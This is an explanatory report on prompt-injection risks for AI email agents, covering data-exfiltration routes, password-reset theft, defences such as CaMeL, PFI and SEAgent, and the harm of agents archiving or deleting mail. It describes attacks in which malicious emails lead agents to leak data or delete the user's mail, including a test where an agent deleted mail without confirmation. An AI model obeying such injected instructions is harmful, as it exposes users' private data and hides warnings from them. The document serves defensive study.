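Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes a system as open to this kind of theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and a way to communicate with the outside. Kim and colleagues point to a similar rule for web browsers, where no component should have all three of untrusted data, an unsafe implementation and high privilege.

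An email agent has the first two parts of the trifecta as soon as it can read the inbox, since the inbox contains private mail and anyone can send mail to it. A user can't remove either part completely without making the agent useless. It's more practical to cut off outward communication, but blocking "send" stops only one of the ways data can leave.

| Outward route | How the data leaves | What closes it |
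|---|---|---|
| Sending, replying or forwarding | In a message | Blocking the sending tools |
| A forwarding filter | The provider sends later mail to another address | Blocking changes to settings |
| Opening a web page | In the page's address, as in ShadowLeak | Removing the browser or limiting it to listed sites |
| An image in the agent's answer | The user's app requests the image from an address that contains the data | Refusing to load images from unlisted sites |
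| A link in the agent's answer | In the link's address, if the user clicks it | Removing links from answers |
| Another connected service | In a shared file, a calendar invitation or a public comment | Blocking writes that outsiders can see |

This table is incomplete. Willison considers the possible routes almost limitless, because any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data. Some tools have all three parts by themselves. His example is a GitHub connector that could read public comments from strangers, read private code, and publish changes that anyone could see.

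The user therefore has to consider all of an agent's tools together. Someone who connects a read-only mail tool and later adds a web browser has completed the trifecta without changing any mail permission. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed nearly all of the dozens of attacks he had collected, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. They can't do this for tools that users combine themselves.

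The trifecta is a good test for theft but not for other kinds of harm. A malicious email could get the agent to trash a warning from the bank even if the agent had no way to send data out. The test also treats outward communication as all or nothing, although an agent that can write only to its owner's accountant is much less useful to an attacker than one that can open any web page.

### Password resets and login codes

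Permission to read a mailbox can give access to much more than the mail in it, because many websites use email to confirm who someone is. An attacker can ask a website to reset the user's password, and the website will send a reset link to the user's inbox. If the attacker can get the agent to leak that link, they may be able to take over the account. The same applies to websites that email a code at each login.

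This attack works only if the agent reads and leaks the message before the login code or reset link in it expires. Login codes usually last minutes, and reset links last hours or days. An agent that checks every new message as it arrives therefore gives the attacker many more opportunities than one the user runs once a week. Also, if the agent can't trash mail, the unexpected reset message stays in the inbox, where the user may notice it.

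### Hiding some of the mail

One response is to keep the most dangerous messages away from the agent, as AgentCloak does by withholding security and financial mail. An agent can't leak a reset link it never received, however persuasive the attacker's email is. Withholding bank statements also makes the agent unlikely to trash them.

The hard part is deciding which messages to hide. Suppose a mailbox contains 10,000 messages, 300 of them sensitive. If a filter misses 2% of the sensitive messages and wrongly hides 1% of the rest (rates invented for illustration), the agent would still see 6 sensitive messages and would not see 97 harmless ones.

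The 6 are more dangerous because an attacker may need only one. The 97 are a nuisance in everyday use. If the user asks the agent to find a plane ticket that the filter misclassified as financial mail, the agent may answer that there isn't one, and the user might believe it. A list of hidden messages, visible only to the user, would make such mistakes easier to find.

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can leave private mail exposed if its categories are too narrow. In Radware's test, the stolen details came from an email about a new employee, which was neither security nor financial mail. Medical results and family arguments would also get through. A separate folder or mailbox containing only chosen messages would protect such mail better.

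An agent that only tidies up would lose little from a delay. If it can't see any message until a day after arrival, every login code it reads will almost certainly have expired. The delay doesn't require judging what a message contains, but it makes the agent useless for urgent mail.

### CaMeL: a plan, labels and a check

Another response is to let the agent read everything but control where the contents can go. A data-flow rule does this by checking where the data in a tool call came from and where it is going. It can let the agent open a page that the user named but not one whose address contains text from an email, whereas an ordinary action filter can only allow or block a tool like a web browser, perhaps with a list of sites. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits any outgoing mail, an injected instruction can still get sensitive data out in a plausible-looking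 message.

The best-known system of this kind is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that it builds on a design he proposed in 2023 with two language models. A privileged model can use tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name, so it can pass them on without reading them.

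Willison's design prevents an email from adding steps to a task, but the DeepMind researchers showed that an attacker can still change the data used in those steps. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in a document, text in that document can get it to return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the file as planned, but to the attacker.

CaMeL adds labels and checks to deal with this. Suppose a user says, "Send Priya the delivery date from Dana's last email. Priya's address is in there too." In simplified form, with invented tool names, the plan might look like this:

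```python
message = last_email_from("Dana")
date    = ask_reader("What is the delivery date?", message)
address = ask_reader("What is Priya's address?", message)
send_email(to=address, body=date)
```

CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone. It hasn't seen Dana's email and won't see it later.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan line by line. It fetches the email and attaches labels to it. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these as a record of where a value came from and who may read it.
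3. The quarantined model (`ask_reader` in the plan) extracts the date and the address. The interpreter keeps track of the fact that both came from Dana's email.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that looks at the call and the labels and allows or refuses it. The policy might allow sending only to trusted addresses. Priya's address came from an email, so if it isn't already on the user's list of trusted addresses, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the message.

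An instruction in Dana's email to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because the plan has no step for that and an email can't add one. But if the email contains a false address for Priya, the plan will use it, and only the check in the fourth step can catch the mistake.

CaMeL would probably have stopped ShadowLeak. Its plan for researching the day's emails would have been to fetch them, have the quarantined model summarize them, and perhaps search the web for terms in the user's request. The malicious email couldn't have added a step to open the attacker's page. But if the user had asked the agent to follow up on links in the emails, the plan would have included opening pages, and protection would have depended on the policy.

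#### How well CaMeL works

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for Progent, with comparable task performance. That is hard to reconcile with the *SecureClaw* tests, in which CaMeL completed fewer than half as many tasks as Progent. However, *SecureClaw* promotes its own system, so its tests may understate how well CaMeL can perform.

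Tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues may explain part of the gap. They ran CaMeL with five models on an extended version of AgentDojo in which agents delegate work to other agents. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, even though the researchers had turned off all the policies and relied on fixed plans alone. They also designed a stricter version of CaMeL, which reduced the number of completed tasks, but this loss tended to shrink as models became more capable and was modest for the strongest ones. This makes sense because the privileged model has to write a working program before seeing any of the data. Results from older models may therefore make CaMeL look less practical than it now is.

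CaMeL needs extra model calls to read untrusted text, but Willison notes that a smaller, cheaper model can do this reading. That model could run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the privileged model would never receive the user's mail. This would be a considerable benefit for a personal inbox.

Writing and maintaining the policies is likely to be the larger burden. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking such policies through. A strict policy also produces more approval prompts.

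CaMeL also checks each call only when the agent is about to make it, so a plan can run for an hour and then fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their system maps every order in which the plan's steps could run and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the problem to the model, which can then repair the plan. This check also allows rules about sequence, such as requiring confirmation before a certain action. The system still needs CaMeL's original checks because some facts, such as the address in Dana's email, aren't known until the plan runs.

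#### When agents pass text to each other

CaMeL can fail if one agent's untrusted data becomes another agent's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL with its policies turned off. One agent read a database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A malicious instruction in the database led the messaging agent to email the summary to an outside address as well.

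The coordinating agent had correctly treated the database text as untrusted, but it then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so the untrusted text reached the part that writes plans.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by having agents pass instructions and data separately, with the labels attached to the data. After this change, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, but the agents completed fewer tasks. The problem matters for email because people increasingly use their mail agent through a general assistant. If that assistant copies text from a web page into a request such as "send this to Julie", the mail agent must be able to distinguish the user's words from the copied text.

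### Prompt Flow Integrity

Kim and colleagues propose Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI) as a defence against prompt injection and data injection. Like CaMeL, it separates the model that acts from the model that reads untrusted text. A trusted agent has full access to the tools but receives only a placeholder, such as `#DATA0`, in place of each untrusted email. When it needs information from the email, it queries an untrusted agent, which has a much weaker access token, and receives the answer as another placeholder.

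PFI's trusted agent chooses each step as it goes, so it doesn't need a complete plan at the start. It can ask to treat part of an email as instructions if the user wants that. PFI shows the user the text and where it came from, and continues only if the user approves. This would let an agent handle "do what my manager's email asks", which CaMeL can't do safely with a plan written before anyone has read the email.

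PFI also alerts the user whenever untrusted data is about to go into a sensitive tool call or the final answer. The user can trust the source once, always or never.

Kim and colleagues tested PFI on AgentDojo's 97 tasks with four models from 2024. They changed ten tasks to use less trustworthy data and added 97 attacks that plant false information or phishing links instead of instructions. The right half of the table gives the share of tasks in which at least one attack succeeded.

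| Model | Tasks completed without PFI | With PFI | Tasks successfully attacked without PFI | With PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 62% | 81% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 48% | 64% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 65% | 39% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% | 47% | 47% | 0% |

PFI reduced the share of tasks each model completed by 15 to 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues examined 108 of the failures and attributed about three quarters to the trusted agent misusing placeholders or asking the untrusted agent badly formed questions. Newer models might do better, or developers could train a model to use placeholders. PFI also raised the average time per task from 5.5 to 8.9 seconds and the average cost from about 1.6 to 3.0 cents. Most users would probably accept both increases.

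Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever PFI alerted the user, so the 0% leaves out attacks that users would approve after seeing the alert. PFI's alerts include the text itself and its source, which should help, but some users would still approve an attack, just as most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

An agent that clears an inbox could also trigger too many alerts. PFI averaged 1.5 alerts per task on AgentDojo, compared with 4.1 for a system that raised an alert for every tool call, but AgentDojo's tasks are short. PFI classifies a message as trusted or untrusted based on its sender, and trashing is a sensitive action, so an agent that trashes 400 newsletters from unfamiliar senders could trigger hundreds of alerts.

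A list of trusted senders would reduce the number. In the tests, the list included everyone at the user's company, a few personal contacts, and automated addresses from companies like Netflix. However, if an attacker takes over a colleague's account, the trusted agent will read the attacker's email as trusted text.

### SEAgent

SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gives every tool five labels instead of labeling each piece of data. Three labels indicate whether the tool acts on something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; and how sensitive the action is. The other two indicate whether the data it returns is trustworthy and whether that data is private. A language model proposes the labels and a person corrects them.

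As the agent works, SEAgent draws a graph of how information has passed between tools, agents and databases. Before each call, it checks the graph for a forbidden path. One of its rules blocks the email-sending tool if the agent has already read highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks write or execute calls of moderate or high sensitivity if the agent has read unfiltered data from outside. SEAgent doesn't determine whether the earlier data influenced the later call, so it is simpler than CaMeL but much cruder.

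On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to 0%. Without protection, the rate in the workspace tasks, which include email, was 26.5%. Ji and colleagues measured ordinary performance on a different benchmark, API-Bank, which has 214 tasks and 52 tools.

| Tools in the task | Correct tool calls without SEAgent | With SEAgent | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
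| One | 70% | 75% | 0% |
| Two | 79% | 71% | 0% |
| Three or more | 63% | 68% | 5% |

The running time was about the same with and without SEAgent. In a second test, with a component that manages the agent's memory between requests, SEAgent used about a third more tokens, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

These results are good, but they don't show how much useful work SEAgent's rules would block in AgentDojo, because the attacks and ordinary tasks came from different benchmarks. The rules could block a lot of email work, since an inbox is full of unfiltered text from outside. If the owner labels the inbox that way and labels trashing as a moderately sensitive write, SEAgent won't let the agent trash anything after it reads a single message. The owner could label trashing as less sensitive, but then the rule would no longer stop a malicious email from getting other mail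 trashed.

The published rules also seem to miss the route used in ShadowLeak. The rule about personal data covers only the email-sending tool, and the rule about outside data covers only writing and executing. Opening a web page would normally count as reading, so neither rule would apply, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults would instead block the call unless a rule allowed it. An owner can fix this gap by adding a rule against any path from private mail to an external tool, but this would also stop the agent from searching the web after reading mail.

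### What data-flow rules leave open

All three systems depend on someone to label sources correctly and write suitable rules. Even then, an attacker can influence a permitted step. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home, where the owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had planted a different ID in that message. CaMeL made the correct plan and followed it, but gave access to the attacker. A policy that required the owner to confirm any ID taken from a message could have caught this, if the owner could tell the two IDs apart.

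An email agent faces the same problem when it sorts mail. A CaMeL plan might use the quarantined model to decide whether each message is a newsletter, then archive the newsletters. Untrusted text can't add a new action to this plan, but it can affect which messages the plan archives. A malicious message can affect only the decision about itself if the quarantined model reads one message at a time, but it could change the decisions about forty-nine others if the model reads fifty at once to save money.

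The answer shown to the user is harder to protect. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and a malicious email leads the quarantined model to report that the bank has changed its phone number. The agent hasn't sent anything or opened any page, and the user requested the summary. The user may then call the false number and give the attacker the information.

Kim and colleagues treat this as an attack, so PFI alerts the user when the final answer contains untrusted data. But a summary of mail from strangers always contains untrusted data, so the alert would appear on nearly every summary, even when nothing was wrong, and users would soon learn to dismiss it. Showing the sender beside each statement in the summary, with a link to the original message, would probably help more. The user could then see that the bank's new phone number came from an address they didn't recognize.

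## Harm from permitted archiving and deletion

A gateway can block every way mail can leave an account and still let the agent archive and trash messages. Either action can harm the owner by keeping them from seeing a message in time.

### How email intruders hide warnings

Criminals who break into mailboxes already delete or hide emails to conceal fraud. In October 2025, Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-2657 had diverted the salaries of employees at American universities. The group tricked employees into giving up their login codes (some accounts didn't require one), then created an inbox rule to delete or hide warning emails from Workday, the service that held their payroll details. It then logged in to Workday as the employee and changed the bank account for future salary payments, and Workday's warnings about the change never reached the employee's inbox. Some of the rules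 had names made up only of dots or quotation marks, which are easy to overlook in a list.

Microsoft found that the group used 11 compromised accounts at three universities to send phishing emails to nearly 6,000 accounts at 25 universities. Microsoft doesn't report how many people lost pay. The intruders had to send mail for the phishing, but to change the payroll details they only had to hide certain messages.

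Microsoft's *Investigating Storm-2755* describes similar thefts from employees in Canada. This second group emailed personnel departments in the victim's name to ask for the change. According to Help Net Security's *Poisoned “Office 365” search results lead to stolen paychecks*, the group first created a rule that moved replies containing words like "bank" or "direct deposit" to a hidden folder. Moving the replies was enough to keep the victim from seeing them and noticing the fraud, so the rule didn't have to delete anything.

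Other intruders have deleted warnings about the break-in itself. *Hide Artifacts* (2021), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives two examples. A group called FIN4 created rules that deleted emails containing words such as "hacked" and "malware". Another group, Scattered Spider, targeted the mailboxes of security staff and deleted messages from their companies' security products.

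Hiding mail may also have helped to defeat an approval requirement in a 2020 fraud against two American charities. One charity invested money for the other, and withdrawals over $10,000 needed approval from an authorized person. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Olusegun Adejorin sent fraudulent requests from employees' accounts and had the emails moved to an "inconspicuous location" in one employee's mailbox. The fraud took more than $7.5 million. A jury convicted him in December 2025, but *Nigerian National Convicted by Federal Jury of Wire Fraud, Aggravated Identity Theft* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland) doesn't mention the hidden emails, so that detail remains an allegation. He received eight years in prison (Peoples Gazette, *U.S. court jails Nigerian Olusegun Adejorin eight years for stealing $7.5 million*, 2026).

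### What carries over to an agent

None of these intruders is known to have used an AI agent, so applying the cases to agents is an inference. An agent that can archive and trash mail can do what the rules did. An attacker could commit the fraud elsewhere, for instance with a stolen payroll password, and use a malicious email to get the agent to hide the warning. The attacker would then not need to break into the mailbox.

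An agent is a less reliable way for an attacker to hide a warning than an inbox rule, because the agent may not act on the malicious email. If the agent runs only once a week, the owner will probably see the warning before the agent archives or deletes it.

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* described a test in which Claude worked through an inbox in a browser. A malicious email, disguised as a message from the user's employer, contained a request to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation. New defences stopped this attack. Across 123 varied test cases, they reduced the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. All the tests used a mode in which Claude worked largely without confirmations.

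Newer models resist these attacks much better. Anthropic reports an attack success rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8, but on a different set of internal tests, so comparing the two figures doesn't give an exact measure of the improvement. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an email with hidden instructions designed to take over the agent when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. In another demonstration, reported in VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, a malicious browser extension got Claude to delete evidence from the sent folder. These demonstrations make it plausible that an attacker could get an agent to hide one chosen warning, but neither is a direct test of this.

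### Deadlines and evidence

An agent can also hide an important message by mistake, partly because important messages often look like unimportant ones. The open-source Gmail connector mailwarden helps the agent sort mail by providing signals such as "automated", which it detects from technical headers or a no-reply sender. A shop's receipt, a bank's fraud warning and a notice of a court date can all come from no-reply addresses. If the user tells the agent to archive automated mail, all three may leave the inbox. The court notice would still be in the account, but the owner may not look for it until after the hearing.

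Old mail can also become important later. A delivery notice is clutter until the customer disputes the delivery, and a landlord's reply about a leak may matter only when the tenancy ends. An agent that trashes everything older than a year will probably discard very little that the owner needs, but the owner won't know which messages those are until a dispute begins.

Companies can protect evidence with a litigation hold, which preserves a mailbox's contents even if the user deletes them. According to Microsoft's *Recoverable Items folder in Exchange Online*, a hold also keeps the original when somebody edits a message. But it can't recover mail that the server erased before the hold began. If a user deletes a folder they created, the messages remain recoverable for a time but the folder doesn't, even under a hold, so someone who had sorted years of correspondence by client would have to sort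 it again.

### Searches that return the wrong messages

An agent that moves mail in bulk usually selects it with a search, and the search results can be wrong. On 15 August 2026, the developer of mailwarden ran three searches in a mailbox of about 70,000 messages and checked each result against its current labels. Many conversations that Gmail had returned as unread were already read.

| Search | Conversations returned | Unread | Already read |
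|---|---|---|---|
| Unread mail in the Updates category | 131 | 17 | 114 (87%) |
| The same, but only outside the inbox | 128 | 14 | 114 (89%) |
| All unread mail outside the inbox | 235 | 99 | 136 (58%) |

The developer's explanation is that Gmail searches an index, a separate record of the mailbox that can be out of date about what the user has read.

The three rows are not independent. The second search is a narrower version of the first, and the third should include everything in the second. If so, the same 114 conversations account for all the errors in the first two rows and most of those in the third. Outside the Updates category, only 22 of the third search's 107 results were wrong, or about 21%.

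An agent asked to trash the results of the second search would trash 114 conversations that the user had read and perhaps kept on purpose, along with the 14 they meant. Receipts, bills and statements also tend to go in Gmail's Updates category. The developer warns that an agent using this search could archive mail the user never meant to touch, but that example doesn't quite work because mail outside the inbox is already archived.

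This result comes from one mailbox and was self-reported by a developer promoting a feature that corrects the problem. A second mailbox showed no errors, but it was roughly a thousand times smaller and contained no mail that someone had archived unread, so the error could not have appeared there. The developer doesn't know the cause but has published a script that anyone can use to repeat the measurement without changing their mail. For now, the figures are good evidence that such errors happen but not a reliable measure of how common they are.

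The connector's search tool filters out messages that don't match the request, but its bulk tool doesn't, because checking thousands of messages one by one would take too long. One passage of the documentation states that bulk actions run on exactly the requested set, but a more detailed passage contradicts it. The bulk tool does list the conditions it couldn't verify. A trial run doesn't expose wrong matches, because it repeats the same search and returns only the number of messages found. An approval prompt that shows only a number doesn't expose them either, since "Trash 128 conversations?" would look reasonable to the user. It is safer for the agent to run the search tool first, then act on the specific messages it returns.

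### How far the user can undo each action

The table ranks four actions from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Action | How to undo it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | Move the message back to the inbox | None |
| Trash | Move the message out of the trash | 30 days in Gmail; varies in Microsoft 365 |
| Permanently delete | Ask an administrator, if there is one | 25 days in Google Workspace; usually 14 in Microsoft 365 |
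| Create a filter that trashes mail | Delete the filter, then recover each message separately | A separate limit for each message |

In a personal Gmail account, the user can't recover a message after it has spent 30 days in the trash or after somebody selects "Delete forever", according to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*. Google Workspace administrators have another 25 days to restore it, or 55 in total if it went through the trash, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. They can't restore drafts, labels or messages deleted from the spam folder. An agent that wrongly marks a message as spam can therefore do more lasting damage than one that trashes it.

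Microsoft 365 deletes email in two stages. A deleted message first goes to the Deleted Items folder, and how long it stays there depends on the organization. University of Delaware's *Exchange Online* gives 30 days and University of Oxford's *How to recover deleted emails* gives 90, while Boston University's *Size and Retention Limits* lists no limit. After that, the user can still recover the message for 14 days by default, which an administrator can extend to 30. If the user or a program purges it sooner, only an administrator may be able to recover it. For personal Outlook.com accounts, an answer on Microsoft's question page *how to recover deleted emails* gives 30 days for each stage.

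These periods can be shorter in practice because Microsoft limits the size of the Recoverable Items folder. If the folder gets too full, the server erases the oldest deletions first. An agent that deletes a very large amount of mail could therefore leave less time to recover earlier deletions.

A filter comes last because its damage keeps growing. Suppose an agent creates a Gmail filter that trashes everything from the user's bank, and the user finds it after 100 days. The user can quickly delete the filter and recover the last 30 days of mail from the trash, but can't recover mail from the first 70 days. In a company, an administrator could restore another 25 days, leaving 45 days of bank mail that nobody can recover.

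A connector built to prevent theft can still allow harmful archiving and deletion. For security reasons, mailwarden has no tools for sending mail and can't create forwarding filters, but it can create filters that trash mail. The filter tools are on by default, but an owner can turn them off and keep the tools for archiving and trashing.

All these periods help only if the user notices the loss in time. A user who misses a payroll warning will probably find out when their salary doesn't arrive on the next payday, while the warning is still in the trash. But a homeowner might not discover a missing home insurance renewal notice until they make a claim months later. Archived mail has no recovery deadline, but users won't search for a message they don't know exists.

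### Twenty messages an hour for eight hours

A rate limit can bound the number of messages the user has to recover. Suppose a gateway lets an agent archive or trash 20 messages an hour, and the owner leaves it running overnight for eight hours. However badly the agent behaves, it can move at most

20 × 8 = 160 messages.

At 15 seconds a message, the owner could check all 160 messages in 40 minutes, which is a tolerable amount of work after a bad night. If the gateway resets its count on the hour, the maximum rises to 180, because a run from 10:30 pm to 6:30 am touches nine clock hours.

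The limit is much less effective if the harm depends on which message disappears. Suppose one of the 3,000 messages in an inbox warns that someone has changed the owner's payroll details. If the agent picks 160 messages at random, it has about a 5% chance of hiding the warning. But an attacker who gets the agent to look for that message needs only one action, which even a limit of one message a night would permit.

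The limit of 160 holds only if the gateway counts every message in a bulk call and blocks filters, because it can't count the messages a filter moves.

### Measures that help

Instead of trashing a message, the agent can add a review label such as "Suggested for deletion" and leave the message in the inbox. The owner later looks through the labelled messages together and trashes them. The recovery period doesn't start until then, and the owner can spot a mistake in the search more easily from a list of senders and subjects than from a count of messages. Much of this benefit is lost if the agent also archives the messages, because a warning among them would be out of sight until the next review. The OneCLI rules for Gmail block the agent from adding any label, so the owner would need to make an exception for this one.

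An agent can also temporarily archive messages it isn't sure about. The snooze tool in mailwarden removes a conversation from the inbox, gives it a dated label, and returns it marked as unread once the date has passed. This depends on a regular check for labels that are due, which the owner should schedule separately because the conversation would stay archived if the agent failed to run the check.

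**Delayed execution.** A gateway can delay a request so that a person has time to cancel it. KruxOS's *Connect Gmail*, the documentation for an early version of a system for running agents, lists a default delay of 30 seconds for sending mail and changing labels. Deleted messages remain recoverable for 24 hours. Thirty seconds might let a user catch an email to the wrong person, but it's too short for someone who is asleep, and it would barely have helped Yue, who took about a minute to object.

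Trashing is rarely urgent, so a gateway could delay it for a day or more with almost no downside. Meanwhile, the message should stay in the inbox, where the owner may see it. The same delay works for archiving if the owner can tolerate a messier inbox. KruxOS also lets the agent cancel its own requests, which is harmless here because cancelling leaves the mail where it was.

The owner can list protected senders, such as their bank, payroll service and doctor, whose mail the agent must never move. Before moving a message, the gateway checks the sender and refuses the request if the sender is on the list. Listing Workday's domain would have stopped an agent from hiding the warnings that Storm-2657 deleted. If an attacker forges a protected address, usually the only result is that a fraudulent message stays in the inbox.

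A list of protected senders can't include senders the owner hasn't thought of. The owner might not think to list the personnel department, whose replies Storm-2755 hid, or an opponent's lawyer, whose first letter comes from an unknown address. For trashing, it is therefore better to let the agent trash mail only from named senders, such as particular newsletters. This follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, since the agent can't trash mail from anyone new. A list of protected senders is more practical for archiving, where the agent has to handle a wider range of mail.

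A daily digest of what the agent archived and trashed gives the owner a chance to notice a mistake within a day, well before Gmail permanently deletes trashed messages after 30 days. The gateway should write the digest from its own records, because an agent that has lost an instruction or read a malicious email may leave things out. It should also send the digest somewhere the agent can't reach, since the agent could otherwise archive it.

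A daily list of 160 subject lines is tedious, and people will soon stop reading it. Grouping the newsletters by sender and putting unfamiliar or rarely seen senders at the top would help. The summary tool in mailwarden already groups mail by sender and counts the newsletters, but it describes the mailbox to the agent before the agent acts and doesn't report to the owner afterwards.

A digest can omit detail if a full log exists elsewhere and the agent can't edit it. To put messages back after an accident, the owner needs the ID of every message the agent moved, the time of the move and the original folder. In Exchange, Microsoft points investigators to separate events for moving a message to Deleted Items and for the two kinds of deletion that follow. The logs also show new inbox rules, which MITRE ATT&CK recommends auditing regularly. Microsoft warns that a mailbox can't save new audit entries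 in its folder for recoverable items once that folder reaches its maximum size, so a company should keep a copy of the log outside the mailbox.

A log doesn't alert anyone by itself. Microsoft had to combine Exchange's records with Workday's to detect Storm-2657's thefts, because deleting a single notification looked ordinary until investigators saw a payroll change on the same day. Someone with a personal inbox is unlikely to do that kind of analysis, and will probably open the log only after a digest or a missed payment prompts them to.
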